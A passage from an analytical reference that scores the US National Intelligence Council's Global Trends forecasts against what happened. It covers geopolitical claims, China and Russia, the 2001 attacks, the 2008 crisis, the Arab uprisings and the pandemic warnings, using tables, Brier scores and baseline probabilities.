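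Accuracy is also only one of three yardsticks Riehle finds in use. Another is tradecraft, which covers whether analysts described their sources, explained their uncertainty, considered alternatives and argued clearly. Every year an ODNI group grades a random sample of reports on these points, from 0 to 3. It doesn't regularly grade accuracy because accuracy is so hard to determine. Critics of the system worry that tired graders will score reports mechanically, and that analysts will write to satisfy the standards instead of thinking creatively. Good tradecraft should make accurate judgments more likely, but confirming that requires measuring accuracy too.

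Riehle's third yardstick is whether the analysis made a difference to a decision-maker, which he considers the most crucial test and the hardest to measure. His main example is a classified estimate that the NIC produced in October 1990. It forecast that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within a year and break apart, with severe violence between its communities. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence the following June, and the wars followed. The estimate was excellent by the first two yardsticks, but it had little effect on US policy.

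Riehle takes the explanation from a 2015 study by Gregory Treverton, later the NIC chairman, and Renanah Miles. Senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and the rest of Eastern Europe. Two of the most important readers, Brent Scowcroft and Lawrence Eagleburger, considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and did not want to accept the estimate's conclusion. The estimate also gave them nothing to act on, because it concluded that the United States and its allies could do little to hold the country together.

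## Scoring the claims about states, wars and economic crises

Readers can get population and oil figures from specialist agencies, so the value of a Global Trends report depends mostly on its political claims. The table below scores twelve of these from the text of Global Trends 2010 on ODNI's website. The selection and verdicts are this reference's own. The claims were chosen because they are easy to check, so they are not a fair sample of the edition. The last column scores a hypothetical forecast from 1997 that nothing would change.

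| Claim for 2010 | What happened | NIC | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea transformed, ending military tension on the peninsula | The Kim family still ruled. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 and shelled a South Korean island in 2010 | Wrong | Right |
| Saddam Hussein gone from power in Iraq | A US-led invasion toppled him in 2003 | Right | Wrong |
| A Palestinian state in fact, if not in law | Palestinians governed Gaza and parts of the West Bank, but Israel controlled the airspace and most of the borders | Wrong | Right |
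| Mexico's long-ruling party, the PRI, no longer dominant | It lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000 | Right | Wrong |
| A smooth succession to Nelson Mandela in South Africa | Thabo Mbeki took over after the 1999 election | Right | No clear baseline |
| Russia still economically weak | Its economy grew by about three-quarters between 1997 and 2010 | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
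| Russia too weak to project force beyond its close neighbours | It invaded Georgia, a neighbour, in 2008 and fought no war farther away | Right | Right |
| China not East Asia's dominant military power | The United States still was | Right | Right |
| No country, ideology or movement threatening US interests on a global scale | Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States in September 2001, and it and its followers struck on four continents | Wrong | Wrong |
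| An enlarged NATO as the main vehicle for joint military action | NATO grew from 16 members to 28. It led the force in Afghanistan but not the invasion of Iraq | Mostly right | Wrong |
| Taiwan's status unresolved | It was unresolved | Right | Right |
| India still outside the nuclear test-ban treaty | India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and never signed | Right | Right |

If the "mostly" verdicts count as full ones, the NIC got eight of the twelve claims right. The last column makes this less impressive, because on the eleven claims with an obvious baseline, the NIC was right seven times and the baseline was right six times.

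They differ on five claims, and in each the NIC expected change. It was right about Saddam Hussein, the PRI and NATO, and wrong about North Korea and the Palestinians. Two of the three changes it correctly forecast were well under way when the public edition came out in November 1997. That July, the PRI had lost its majority in the lower house and NATO had invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join. The NIC deserves some credit because it had finished the text before these events, but its first public readers learned little from either forecast.

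The wording also hurts the score. Ten of the twelve claims are flat statements, and the two about NATO and Taiwan use "likely" or "unlikely". If a flat statement counts as 90 percent confidence and "likely" as 65 percent, the average Brier score is 0.30, whereas answering 50 percent every time would have earned a better score of 0.25. Counting flat statements as 80 percent improves the NIC's score to 0.25, and counting them as 99 percent worsens it to 0.35. The NIC was right on eight of the twelve claims, so it could have beaten the 50 percent forecaster by expressing less confidence.

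Twelve claims are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a single disputed verdict can change the result. Without the claim about Russia's economy, for example, the score of 0.30 would also improve to 0.25. The Council's own Global Trends 2025 describes Russia's "remarkable resurgence" since the late 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with 13 years of weakness. A defender of the claim could say that Russia in 2010 still depended on oil and gas and had a much smaller economy than the United States.

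Whether the forecast of a Palestinian state came true depends on how a state is defined. By 2010 the Palestinian Authority ran ministries and a police force in West Bank cities, and its rival Hamas ran Gaza. A lenient scorer might count that as a de facto state. But the NIC expected the state to result from a settlement that both sides accepted out of "common resignation", and none was reached.

### Saddam Hussein's fall

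The forecast about Saddam Hussein is the boldest hit in the table, but the NIC did not explain how he would lose power. It wrote only that he would be gone, and that the challenge would then be whether a modern, secular government that did not threaten its neighbours would follow. Saddam was 60 in 1997 and had lost a war six years earlier, so a reader might reasonably have expected a coup, an assassination or an illness.

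An American invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003. The NIC discussed US intervention at some length in the 1997 edition, but it was thinking of cases like Rwanda and Bosnia, where outsiders might step in to stop a famine or an ethnic war. It expected constant calls to act "in the name of humanity". It also thought that adversaries were unlikely to repeat Iraq's mistake of meeting the United States in conventional battle, but in 2003 it was the United States that started the war.

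Intelligence agencies do not normally forecast what their own president will do. The NIC acknowledged in its fifth edition that readers, particularly overseas, had criticised earlier editions for saying too little about America's effect on the rest of the world. In Iraq's case, this meant leaving out the United States, whose decision mattered most.

In the same part of Global Trends 2010, the NIC forecast that Iran and Iraq would both try to continue their nuclear programmes. It was right about Iran but wrong about Iraq, which had ended its programme in 1991, according to the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. The belief that Iraq still had or wanted weapons of mass destruction was the main public argument for going to war, so the forecast about Saddam Hussein came true partly because the US government was wrong about Iraq's weapons. The NIC should get the point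 for forecasting that he would be gone by 2010, but no credit for understanding why.

### China, Russia and the United States

It helps to score claims about the larger powers separately on the direction and the speed of change. The NIC consistently expected China to rise but was much worse at judging how fast.

Global Trends 2015 listed China among eight subjects "too tough to call" with confidence, and said that social and economic pressures would challenge the regime's legitimacy and perhaps its survival. It also reported that many experts thought China could grow by 7 percent or more a year for many years. Growth from 2000 to 2015 averaged about 9.7 percent a year. The experts' "or more" covers that, but a reader who planned on 7 percent would have expected the economy to be 2.8 times as large after 15 years, when it was in fact about four times as large.

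Eight years later, the National Intelligence Council wrote that China would have the world's second-largest economy by 2025 if current trends persisted. China already had the third-largest, so it only needed to pass Japan, which it did in 2010. The forecast is formally a hit, but an official who took 2025 as the expected date would have been off by 15 years. The NIC was also inconsistent. On the first page of text in its economy chapter, it wrote that China and India would probably surpass every economy except those of the United States and Japan, and in the next paragraph it ranked both ahead of Japan.

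Outside reviewers told the National Intelligence Council (NIC) that it kept underestimating China's rise, and it then erred in the other direction. *Global Trends 2030* (2012) forecast that China's economy would probably pass that of the United States a few years before 2030. At market exchange rates, China's output rose from about half of America's in 2012 to about three-quarters in 2021, then slipped below two-thirds by 2025. With four years left, China would need a very large change in growth or exchange rates to catch up. Measured by purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in China, it had overtaken the United States by the late 2010s. The forecast did not specify a measure, so it could be heading for a clear miss or could have come true more than a decade early.

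On Russia, the NIC often got the direction wrong as well. In 1997 and 2000 it expected Russia to be weak, with ambitions that exceeded its means. Global Trends 2015 said that Russia would be linked to the international system mainly through its permanent seat on the UN Security Council and would be unable "to project significant military power with conventional means". Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In September 2015, within the report's target year, it began an air campaign in Syria that helped keep Bashar al-Assad in power for another nine years. The claim that Russia could not fight beyond its close neighbours still held in 2010, but the Syrian campaign showed that it no longer did by 2015.

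One reason may be how the NIC measured Russia's capabilities. In the text that ODNI hosts, the NIC wrote that they would be measured more by economic resources than by military power, which had been the measure during the Cold War. Russia did remain far behind the United States economically. But a country with a modest economy can still do a great deal of damage if its leaders are willing to accept the consequences, and much of what readers needed to know was about that willingness.

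The NIC did better at predicting Russia's aims. It wrote in 1997 that if Moscow's next leaders turned to nationalism, they would most likely try to rebuild a sphere of influence over their immediate neighbours. It also wrote that a leader bent on recovering Russia's old status would need years to do it. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, invaded Georgia in 2008 and annexed Crimea in 2014. Global Trends 2015 has also held up in its judgments that Russia was drifting towards authoritarian rule and that Ukrainians across the political spectrum would probably choose independence over a return to Russia's sphere.

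By 2008 the NIC had become more cautious. In Global Trends 2025, under the heading "Boom or Bust", it wrote that Russia could become richer and more powerful or could decline significantly, which covers nearly every outcome. Only its view that a full dictatorship was "unlikely but nevertheless plausible" can be scored. Many observers would say that Russia had become one by 2025, but others would disagree, so a scorer would have to define a dictatorship before checking the outcome.

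The NIC revised its outlook for US power faster than US power actually changed. In 2000 it wrote that American influence would be "unparalleled" in 2015, which was right. In 2004 it still projected US dominance for 2020. In 2008 it foresaw a multipolar world in which the United States would be only the strongest of several important powers, and it called this the most dramatic difference between the two reports. Between those reports the Iraq war had gone badly, and Wall Street had just crashed. A 15-year outlook should change that much in four years only if forecasters have learned something lasting, and the NIC seems to have been reacting partly to the news.

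Whether the 2008 view was right again depends on the measure. The US share of world output rose from about 23 percent in 2008 to about 26 percent in 2025 at market exchange rates, but fell when measured by purchasing power. The United States was plainly less dominant relative to China in 2025 than in 2008, especially at sea, but more dominant relative to Europe and Japan.

### Uri Friedman's review of the 2004 edition

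At the start of 2020, the journalist Uri Friedman reviewed Global Trends 2020 for Defense One. *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* rates the NIC as right on six of thirteen points, partly right on three and wrong on four. Friedman found the report "eerily prescient in some ways" and totally off in others.

He counts as successes the forecasts of strained US alliances, growing competition with China and a crisis over North Korean missiles that could reach the United States. He also credits the NIC with predicting that American influence would decline relative to the rising powers, which struck some readers in 2004 as heresy. He counts as failures an obscure reference to a Palestinian state and the treatment of globalization as something that could slow but hardly reverse.

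Friedman was writing a magazine article and didn't need strict rules, but applying the rules for sorting claims changes his totals considerably. Three of his thirteen points come from the report's fictional scenarios, which cannot be scored one by one. Of these, he counts an "America First" movement as right, a new caliphate as partly right and a clash over Taiwan as wrong.

Two more of his successes are worded in ways that cannot be scored. The NIC wrote that nationalism and fear "could fuel an increasingly antagonistic relationship" between the United States and China, and that some international institutions "may be overwhelmed" and risked becoming obsolete unless they adapted. Both were still useful warnings. By this reference's own recount, Friedman's list without these five points has three right, two partly right and three wrong.

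Friedman's quotations also need checking. Under the heading of Russia as a down-and-out power, he quotes the NIC as arguing that demographic and health problems would "limit the extent to which Russia can be a major global player". He leaves out the rest of the sentence, in which the NIC calls Moscow "likely to be an important partner" for the established powers and for China and India. So the NIC did not dismiss Russia as he implies. But the full sentence makes the forecast look worse, because by 2020 Russia had seized part of Ukraine and interfered in a US election, and was under American and European sanctions.

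Friedman is harsher than necessary on a related forecast. The NIC considered it improbable that Moscow would reassert control over the former Soviet states. By 2020 Russia had taken Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine, but the government in Kyiv was more hostile to Moscow than ever. Friedman fairly reads the forecast as a failure to foresee the use of force, but it was right about who would control Ukraine.

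His comments on China and India support the distinction between direction and speed. He writes that the NIC accurately forecast growth in both countries but presented their rise as twin phenomena, when China's rise mattered far more by 2020. India's economy grew quickly, but it started much smaller and grew more slowly than China's.

### The shocks

The NIC declined in 1997 to forecast sudden breaks, but the first one was already happening. Thailand stopped defending its currency in July, and by November, when the NIC released the public edition of its report, South Korea was asking the International Monetary Fund for a rescue. The NIC nevertheless wrote in the scope note that its judgments still stood, "buttressed by political, economic, and military trends" of that year.

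One of those judgments was that sustained growth would continue across East Asia. Another named Indonesia as an example of a new centre of economic power. Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13 percent in 1998, and its president, Suharto, fell from power that May. The NIC later conceded that it had not foreseen the crisis, though it deserves credit for judging that Indonesia would probably face the most difficult succession in Southeast Asia. Most of the region had recovered by 2010, so somebody who scored only the target year could mark the growth forecast as correct. But the forecast would have been little help to an official preparing for the years in between.

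Global Trends 2015, published nine months before the September 2001 attacks, warned of attacks within the United States, although a 2012 Washington Times article charged that it had ignored the possibility. The report expected asymmetric methods, in which a weaker enemy avoids America's military strengths, to become "the dominant characteristic of most threats to the US homeland". It said such challenges could arise "on US soil", and that foreign governments and groups would try to attack the country's transport, communications, financial and energy networks. It expected some terrorists to try chemical or biological weapons against the United States itself. It also called terrorists based in the Middle East and Southwest Asia the most likely to threaten the country, and expected Afghanistan to remain a haven for them.

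A better criticism is that the NIC emphasized other threats more. On terrorism, it wrote that groups would keep attacking US military and diplomatic facilities abroad and would increasingly target American companies and citizens. For attacks at home, it expected computer networks to replace conventional munitions as the means of delivery. It wrote at length about ballistic missiles from North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and it listed an international terrorist coalition with anti-Western aims among possibilities that differed from its main outlook. A reader would have learned that an attack on American soil was possible, but would probably have worried more about embassies and missiles.

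The 1997 edition is harder to defend. The NIC expected more terrorism, but by hostile states, which would use it to threaten US allies, weaken the American presence in their regions and wear down public support for using force abroad. That does not describe al-Qaeda, a private network that struck New York and Washington. By 2000 the NIC had noticed the trend "toward more diverse, free-wheeling, transnational networks". This was a real improvement, which al-Qaeda's bombing of two US embassies in Africa in 1998 had helped to prompt.

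Global Trends 2015 also contains a partial warning of the 2008 financial crisis. The NIC listed a sustained US downturn first among the things that could stop world growth, and said it would hurt trading partners and might cause "profound instability" in financial markets. All of that happened, but the NIC expected the trouble to start with foreigners losing confidence in an economy that imported too much and saved too little. It started instead with bad American mortgages and overborrowed banks, and frightened investors bought dollars. The warning was useful to anyone preparing for a deep recession, but it pointed bank regulators towards the wrong danger.

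The NIC's main forecast was that global growth would return to the high levels of the 1960s and early 1970s. This was a clear miss, since world output grew by over 5 percent a year in the 1960s but by only about 3 percent a year between 2000 and 2015. The NIC's other general judgment was that the world economy would be prone to crises but good at correcting itself. The world economy avoided a second Great Depression after 2008, but many countries took most of a decade to recover, so optimists and pessimists could both read the judgment as supporting their view.

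The next edition did little better on the crisis. The National Intelligence Council summed up its 2004 report as projecting strong growth "absent major shocks", a condition that means no crash could disprove the forecast. Global Trends 2025 appeared two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so the NIC could describe the crisis but not predict it. The report made a sound short-term judgment that active government policy would probably keep the panic from becoming an extended depression. It also admitted that nobody had anticipated the biggest change in the West, the growth of state power over finance.

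Global Trends 2015 came close to forecasting the Arab uprisings but gave little warning of them. Its list of discontinuities included violent upheavals in Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, following a severe fall in living standards and the failure of Israel and the Palestinians to make even a cold peace. Egypt's president fell in February 2011, but the monarchies in Jordan and Saudi Arabia survived. The list did not include Tunisia, where the first revolt took place, or any of the countries that went on to have civil wars.

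The NIC also thought that information technology would probably destabilize the Middle East by raising expectations and weakening governments' control over what people knew. It was right about the effect, and protesters did use social media to organize in 2011. But it badly underestimated how many people would be affected. It expected internet use there to stay confined to a small elite, yet by 2015 more than a third of Egyptians and most Saudis were online.

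Global Trends 2025, published a little over two years before the revolts, made a more precise forecast. Of the governments in the greater Middle East that were trying to open their economies while keeping authoritarian rule, the NIC thought it likely that only one or two would become genuine democracies, and that one or two would end up in civil disorder because their rulers miscalculated. Tunisia became a democracy and remained one until its president suspended parliament in 2021. Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war. The NIC was right that some rulers would miscalculate, but the violence was much more widespread than it expected.

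It also identified Algeria, Libya, Morocco, Egypt and Tunisia as countries where falling birth rates and a growing workforce might open the way to democracy. Crowds overthrew the rulers of three of the five in 2011. The NIC had imagined governments choosing to liberalize as more people gained a stake in the system, but people with little stake in it acted first. The report's list of countries likely to stay at high risk included Yemen but not Libya or Syria.

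### Global Trends 2025 at its target year

Wirtz and George published their study of the biases in Global Trends 2025 in *Political Science Quarterly* in 2022, three years before the target year. The table below scores ten of the edition's claims as of the end of 2025. As before, this reference chose claims that are easy to check, so the total is not comparable with the one for Global Trends 2010.

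| Claim for 2025 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The United States still the single most powerful country | It was | Right |
| China the second-largest economy | It reached second place in 2010 | Right, but 15 years early |
| India the third-largest economy | At market exchange rates Germany was third, well ahead of India | Wrong |
| A unified Korea, or a confederation, "likely" | North Korea renounced reunification in 2024 | Wrong |
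| Social pressure does not force real democracy on China | The Communist Party kept its monopoly of power | Right |
| Europe heavily dependent on Russia for energy | Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from about 45 percent in 2021 to less than 20 percent | Wrong |
| Iran's nuclear aims clear, and the region either in an arms race or with another way of seeking security | Iran had highly enriched uranium but no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. There was neither an arms race nor a new security system | Mostly wrong |
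| One or two Middle Eastern regimes democratic, one or two in civil conflict | No lasting new democracy and at least three civil wars | Partly right |
| Japan's one-party system "probably" fully disintegrated | The Liberal Democratic Party lost power from 2009 to 2012 but led the government in 2025, with partners | Mostly wrong |
| Haiti poorer and less governable | Gangs controlled most of the capital | Right |

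Four claims were right, one was partly right, and five were wrong or mostly wrong. No single measure of the economy makes the forecast about India correct. By purchasing power, India was third, as forecast, but China was first, so the NIC's ranking was wrong about first place.

Three of the misses were 2008 forecasts of changes that did not happen: that India would reach third place at market exchange rates, that Korea would unify and that Japan's ruling party would not survive. Somebody who assumed no change would have been right each time. The Korean forecast is the most striking because the NIC had made a similar one before. In 1997 it expected North Korea to be transformed within 15 years. In 2004 it expected a crisis over the country's nuclear weapons, which did occur. In 2008 it wrote, "We see a unified Korea as likely by 2025". If "likely" is read as 65 percent, this forecast has a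 Brier score of 0.42.

The NIC has sometimes overestimated the speed of change, despite the complaint that it underestimates it. It underestimated how fast China's economy would grow, but it twice forecast that North Korea's government would give way, and both times the government lasted longer than predicted. It also wrongly forecast a Palestinian state for 2010 and again for 2015. By 2008 it had stopped making that forecast and listed a settlement between Israel and its neighbours among the key uncertainties. Global Trends 2015 did better with a more modest forecast, a "better-than-even chance" of military confrontations in East Asia over 15 years. There were several, including the shelling of a South Korean island in 2010. The NIC rarely came so close to stating a probability, though the forecast was fairly safe because the region had so many disputes.

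The NIC made the opposite mistake on European energy, where it expected Europe's supply relationship with Russia to last and a war ended it. Global Trends 2025, published only three months after Russia invaded Georgia, said that Moscow would try to re-establish a sphere of influence and might use its control over energy to coerce others. But it treated underinvestment in Russian gas fields and corruption as the main risks to Europe's supplies. It expected Germany and Italy to stay attentive to Moscow's interests because they regarded Russia as a reliable supplier. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Germany replaced Russian pipeline gas within a year.

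The NIC also wrote that Brazil, Russia, India and China were unlikely to challenge the international system as Germany and Japan had once done. This was right for Brazil and India but not for Russia, which started the largest war in Europe since 1945. Global Trends 2025 gets credit for a broader claim, that the potential for conflict within and between states was greater than the NIC had thought in 2004. There were more armed conflicts involving a state in 2024 than in any year since 1946. However, the NIC had worried particularly about states fighting over energy and water, and few of these conflicts were mainly about either.

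Its forecast about terrorism was only partly right. The NIC argued in 2008 that al-Qaeda was an ageing group with unachievable aims that was losing supporters by killing fellow Muslims, so it might decay sooner than many people thought. Al-Qaeda did decline, but an offshoot of its Iraqi branch, Islamic State, seized Mosul in 2014, proclaimed a caliphate and drew tens of thousands of foreign recruits before losing its last territory in 2019. The NIC had named a global caliphate as one of the aims that few Muslims found realistic. Most Muslims still found it unrealistic in 2014, but this made little difference because a group can take a city with a few thousand fighters.

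The NIC had allowed for something like this. It expected the terrorist groups of 2025 to include descendants of established groups, and it advised counterterrorism officials to study how a successor to al-Qaeda might develop. That successor already existed in Iraq, so an official who followed the advice in 2008 would have had about five years to find it.

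## Scoring the pandemic warnings

After COVID-19 emerged, readers returned to a one-page box in Global Trends 2025, which the National Intelligence Council published in November 2008. The box describes a new respiratory illness, possibly caused by a coronavirus, that starts somewhere like China and reaches other continents with travellers who feel well. If this counts as a prediction, it is one of the best in the series, but the NIC worded it conditionally, and specialists had been warning of a pandemic for years.

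### From AIDS to a new respiratory disease

Global Trends 2015, published in December 2000, focused mostly on diseases that were already spreading. It predicted that antibiotic resistance and faster movement of people and goods would set back progress against infectious disease, and that AIDS would be a major problem in Africa, India, Southeast Asia, parts of the former Soviet Union and possibly China. AIDS was also one reason its outlook for Africa was darker than in 1997. It mentioned a new epidemic on the scale of AIDS only in its list of discontinuities.

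These forecasts have a mixed record. Drug resistance did get worse, and Russia had a large AIDS epidemic. India's epidemic was much smaller than feared, and in 2007 officials cut their estimate of infections there by about half. The NIC also thought developing countries were likely to see a "surge" in infectious disease, but by 2015 deaths from malaria and AIDS were well below their peaks, largely because donors paid for bed nets and drugs.

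Global Trends 2025 has the series' clearest numbers on disease. The NIC projected that 50 million people would be living with HIV by 2025 if prevention stayed at its 2008 level, and about 25 million if governments fully expanded prevention by 2015. The actual figure in 2024 was about 41 million, between the two projections, as expected if prevention improved but fell short of the full expansion. The NIC was also right that most people with HIV would have access to treatment, and about three-quarters were receiving it. Treatment also raises the total by keeping people with HIV alive.

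The possibility of a new pandemic became a prominent subject in the 2004 edition, a year after an outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. The table lists the main passages on this subject in the four editions published from 2004 until COVID-19.

| Edition | What the NIC wrote | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trends 2020 (December 2004) | Some experts think a new pandemic is "only a matter of time", and it could stop globalization | A possibility, plus other people's undated forecast |
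| Global Trends 2025 (November 2008) | "If a pandemic disease emerges by 2025", it will probably start in a crowded area where people live close to animals, and conflict will become more likely | A conditional forecast, followed by a worst-case scenario |
| Global Trends 2030 (December 2012) | A severe pandemic comes first in a list of eight "Black Swans", events that would cause large-scale disruption | A possibility |
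| Global Trends 2030, "Stalled Engines" scenario | A virus from Southeast Asia kills tens of millions | Fiction |
| Global Trends: Paradox of Progress (January 2017), "Islands" scenario | "The global pandemic of 2023" cuts travel, trade and productivity | Fiction |

The National Intelligence Council (2004) believed that only a major global conflict, which it thought improbable, or a pandemic could stop globalization. It expected terrorist attacks only to slow it.

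In 2012 the National Intelligence Council wrote that nobody could predict which pathogen would spread next, or when or where. It did forecast that humans would "continue to be vulnerable to pandemics", most of which would probably start in animals. It added that a slow-moving pathogen like HIV was "just as likely to emerge by 2030" as a fast one, without giving a probability for either.

The National Intelligence Council should get no credit for the date of the pandemic in its 2017 passage, even though it looks uncannily close, within about three years of the real outbreak. The year is a detail in a story told by an imaginary economist, who looks back on the 20 years since the 2008 financial crisis. He lists the pandemic as one of many setbacks, along with trade barriers, cyber attacks and drought.

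### The five scores

COVID-19 tests several claims, so this section scores each one separately to show which held up. The verdicts are this reference's own and cover only the passages listed above.

| Element | What the NIC wrote | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of disease | 2008: a new respiratory illness, with bird flu strains such as H5N1 as likely candidates and the SARS coronavirus as another possibility | A coronavirus closely related to the one that causes SARS | Mostly right |
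| Place of origin | 2008: "probably" a crowded area with many animals, such as parts of China and Southeast Asia | Doctors first detected it in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million | Right about the place |
| Probability | None in any of the four editions | A pandemic occurred | No score |
| Timing | 2008: "by 2025", but only as part of a condition | China reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019 | No score |
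| Effects | 2004 to 2017: less travel and trade, overwhelmed health services, closed borders, tension between countries | All of these, and much else | Partly right |

The verdict on origin covers only where the pandemic began. The NIC also expected a virus to circulate in livestock and then adapt to people. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus came from an animal or a laboratory accident, so that part of the forecast remains unresolved.

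The 2008 box also describes how an outbreak would spread abroad. Poor monitoring in the country of origin would probably prevent early identification, and weeks might pass before laboratories confirmed a new disease. Travellers with mild symptoms or none would carry it abroad despite travel limits, and new waves would come every few months. Most of this happened, but the laboratories were faster than the NIC expected. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Officials caused much of the delay by reprimanding doctors in Wuhan for sharing warnings and by not confirming until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

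These details are more useful than the resemblance to COVID-19. For example, an official who took seriously the point that travellers without symptoms could spread the disease would not have relied on temperature checks at airports.

### The chance of a pandemic by 2025

Anyone with a list of past pandemics could have supplied the missing probability in 2008. There had been three influenza pandemics since 1900, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. That is three in 108 years, or about 0.028 a year. If pandemics arrive independently and at a constant rate, the expected number in the 17 years from 2008 to 2025 is 17 × 3/108, or about 0.47. The chance of at least one is then

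1 − exp(−0.47) = 0.38, or about 38 percent.

Three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the chance between 9 and 75 percent. The estimate also depends on which pandemics are counted. Of the three, only the 1918 pandemic was deadlier than COVID-19. A reader in 2008 who counted only disasters on that scale would have had one event in 108 years, which gives a chance of about 15 percent.

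The baseline also covers only influenza. Strictly speaking, COVID-19 can't confirm a forecast about influenza pandemics, because a coronavirus causes it. Applying the 38 percent figure to COVID-19 means assuming that influenza's history is a fair guide to new respiratory diseases.

Because the pandemic happened, a forecaster who used the 38 percent baseline would have a Brier score of (0.38 − 1)² = 0.38. That is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent, but a single event can't show that 38 percent was a bad estimate. The NIC can't be scored because its warning could be read as 65 percent, which would score 0.12, or as 10 percent, which would score 0.81.

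Even a rough probability helps someone set a budget. Suppose a severe pandemic would cost $10 trillion. At one every 108 years, the expected loss is about $93 billion a year, and a $10 billion annual programme would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 11 percent. At the higher rate of 0.028 a year, the expected loss is about $280 billion a year, and a 4 percent reduction would be enough. Preparing looks worthwhile at either rate, so the NIC did not need a precise figure. But the phrase "if a pandemic disease emerges" is too vague for this calculation, because it fits a pandemic every 30 years as well as one every 3,000.

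Compared with the baseline, the NIC's warning therefore added a description of how a pandemic might start, spread and affect relations between countries, but no information about how likely one was.

### How to count the 2009 influenza

The World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009, seven months after the NIC published Global Trends 2025. The virus was a new strain of H1N1 from pigs, which doctors first identified in Mexico and California. Researchers later estimated that it killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. That is close to the toll of ordinary seasonal influenza, though many more of the victims were young.

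A 2008 forecast of "a pandemic by 2025" would have come true in 2009, regardless of COVID-19. But the NIC's box opens with a disease that is "novel, highly transmissible, and virulent" and for which there are no adequate countermeasures. The 2009 virus was new and spread easily, but it was not especially deadly, and manufacturers had a vaccine by that autumn. The 2009 pandemic therefore doesn't fit the NIC's description, though it does count under the rule behind the 38 percent baseline, which includes the 1957 and 1968 pandemics even though they were also far milder than 1918.

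WHO had trouble with the same question. Until May 2009, one of its web pages described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". It removed those words shortly before declaring a pandemic, and critics accused it of loosening the definition. A scorer using "WHO declares a pandemic" as the resolution rule would therefore have relied on a disputed definition.

The 2009 pandemic also affects the score for the forecast of where a pandemic would begin. The NIC wrote that it would "probably" begin in a crowded area with close contact between people and animals, and gave China and Southeast Asia as examples. Mexican pig farms arguably fit that description, but Mexico was not one of the examples. If "probably" means 65 percent and the examples define the forecast, the NIC has a miss for 2009 (0.42) and one hit (0.12). The average is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25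 for answering 50 percent both times. A scorer who leaves out 2009 because it was mild will record only the hit.

A better-worded forecast would have avoided most of these arguments. The NIC could have written, for instance, that there was a 40 percent chance that by the end of 2025 a new respiratory disease would kill at least a million people worldwide within two years of its discovery. The 2009 influenza would not have met that test, and COVID-19 would have met it in less than a year.

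### The death toll

In the 2008 box's worst case, about a third of the world's population falls ill and "hundreds of millions" die. In the United States, tens to hundreds of millions fall ill and tens of millions die.

Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, including about 1.2 million in the United States. The true toll is much higher, because many countries tested few people and recorded deaths poorly. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring. The WHO put these at about 15 million for 2020 and 2021 alone, and some estimates for the whole pandemic approach 30 million.

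The NIC's figures for illness were reasonable, because well over a third of the world had probably caught the virus by the end of 2021, though many never felt ill. Its figures for deaths were far too high for COVID-19, since even 200 million would be about seven times the highest of these estimates. But the NIC presented a worst case and noted that death rates vary with the pathogen, so the mismatch isn't an error.

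The box's two death figures fit together oddly. The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million of the 1.8 billion people then alive, equivalent to about 230 million today, so the NIC's worldwide figure is roughly a repeat of 1918. But that pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, equivalent to about 2.2 million now, and the NIC's "tens of millions" is many times that. If both figures are taken at their lowest, 20 million Americans and 200 million people worldwide, Americans would die at more than twice the global rate. The box doesn't explain why a rich country would do so much worse than the rest of the world.

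The fictional pandemic in the 2012 report, "Stalled Engines", came closer to COVID-19. It kills tens of millions of people, including several million in rich countries, and both figures resemble the estimates for COVID-19. But the NIC was wrong about who would suffer most. In the story, the young are particularly susceptible, whereas COVID-19 killed mainly the old. Border controls in the story spare the United States, some of Europe and China the worst, while Southeast Asia is devastated. In reality, the United States had one of the highest death rates among rich countries, and Vietnam and Thailand kept deaths very low through 2020. An official who concluded from the story that wealth and closed borders would protect Americans would have been badly misled.

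### What the NIC conceded in 2021

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021, a year into the pandemic, when reported deaths had passed 2.5 million. In a three-page section on COVID-19, the NIC wrote that earlier editions had "forecasted the potential for new diseases" and imagined scenarios with a pandemic, but admitted that "we lacked a full picture of the breadth and depth" of the disruption a pandemic could cause.

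The first half of that sentence is slightly overstated, because saying that something has the "potential" to happen is not a forecast. The second half is a real concession, and it concerns a subject that an intelligence council should know better than a virologist does.

The NIC then listed the pandemic's effects on societies. Governments were borrowing heavily and intervening more in their economies. People argued along party lines over how to respond, and trust in health authorities fell. Some rulers used the emergency as a pretext to crack down on dissent. Low earners fell further behind, and many women left work to care for relatives. The fight against COVID-19 also drew money and staff away from work on malaria, measles and polio. The NIC called the pandemic's second- and third-order effects "unanticipated".

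Global Trends anticipated some of the effects of COVID-19. The 2004 edition described a pandemic in which travel and trade stopped and governments spent enormous sums on overwhelmed health services. A box in the 2008 edition described countries struggling to control people's movements. In a story in the 2012 edition, governments block Twitter, blaming social media for spreading panic, and rich countries shun poor ones. The main gap was in describing what would happen inside rich democracies. The pandemic passages from 2004 to 2017 contain nothing like the months of lockdown and school closures, or the political fights over masks and vaccines.

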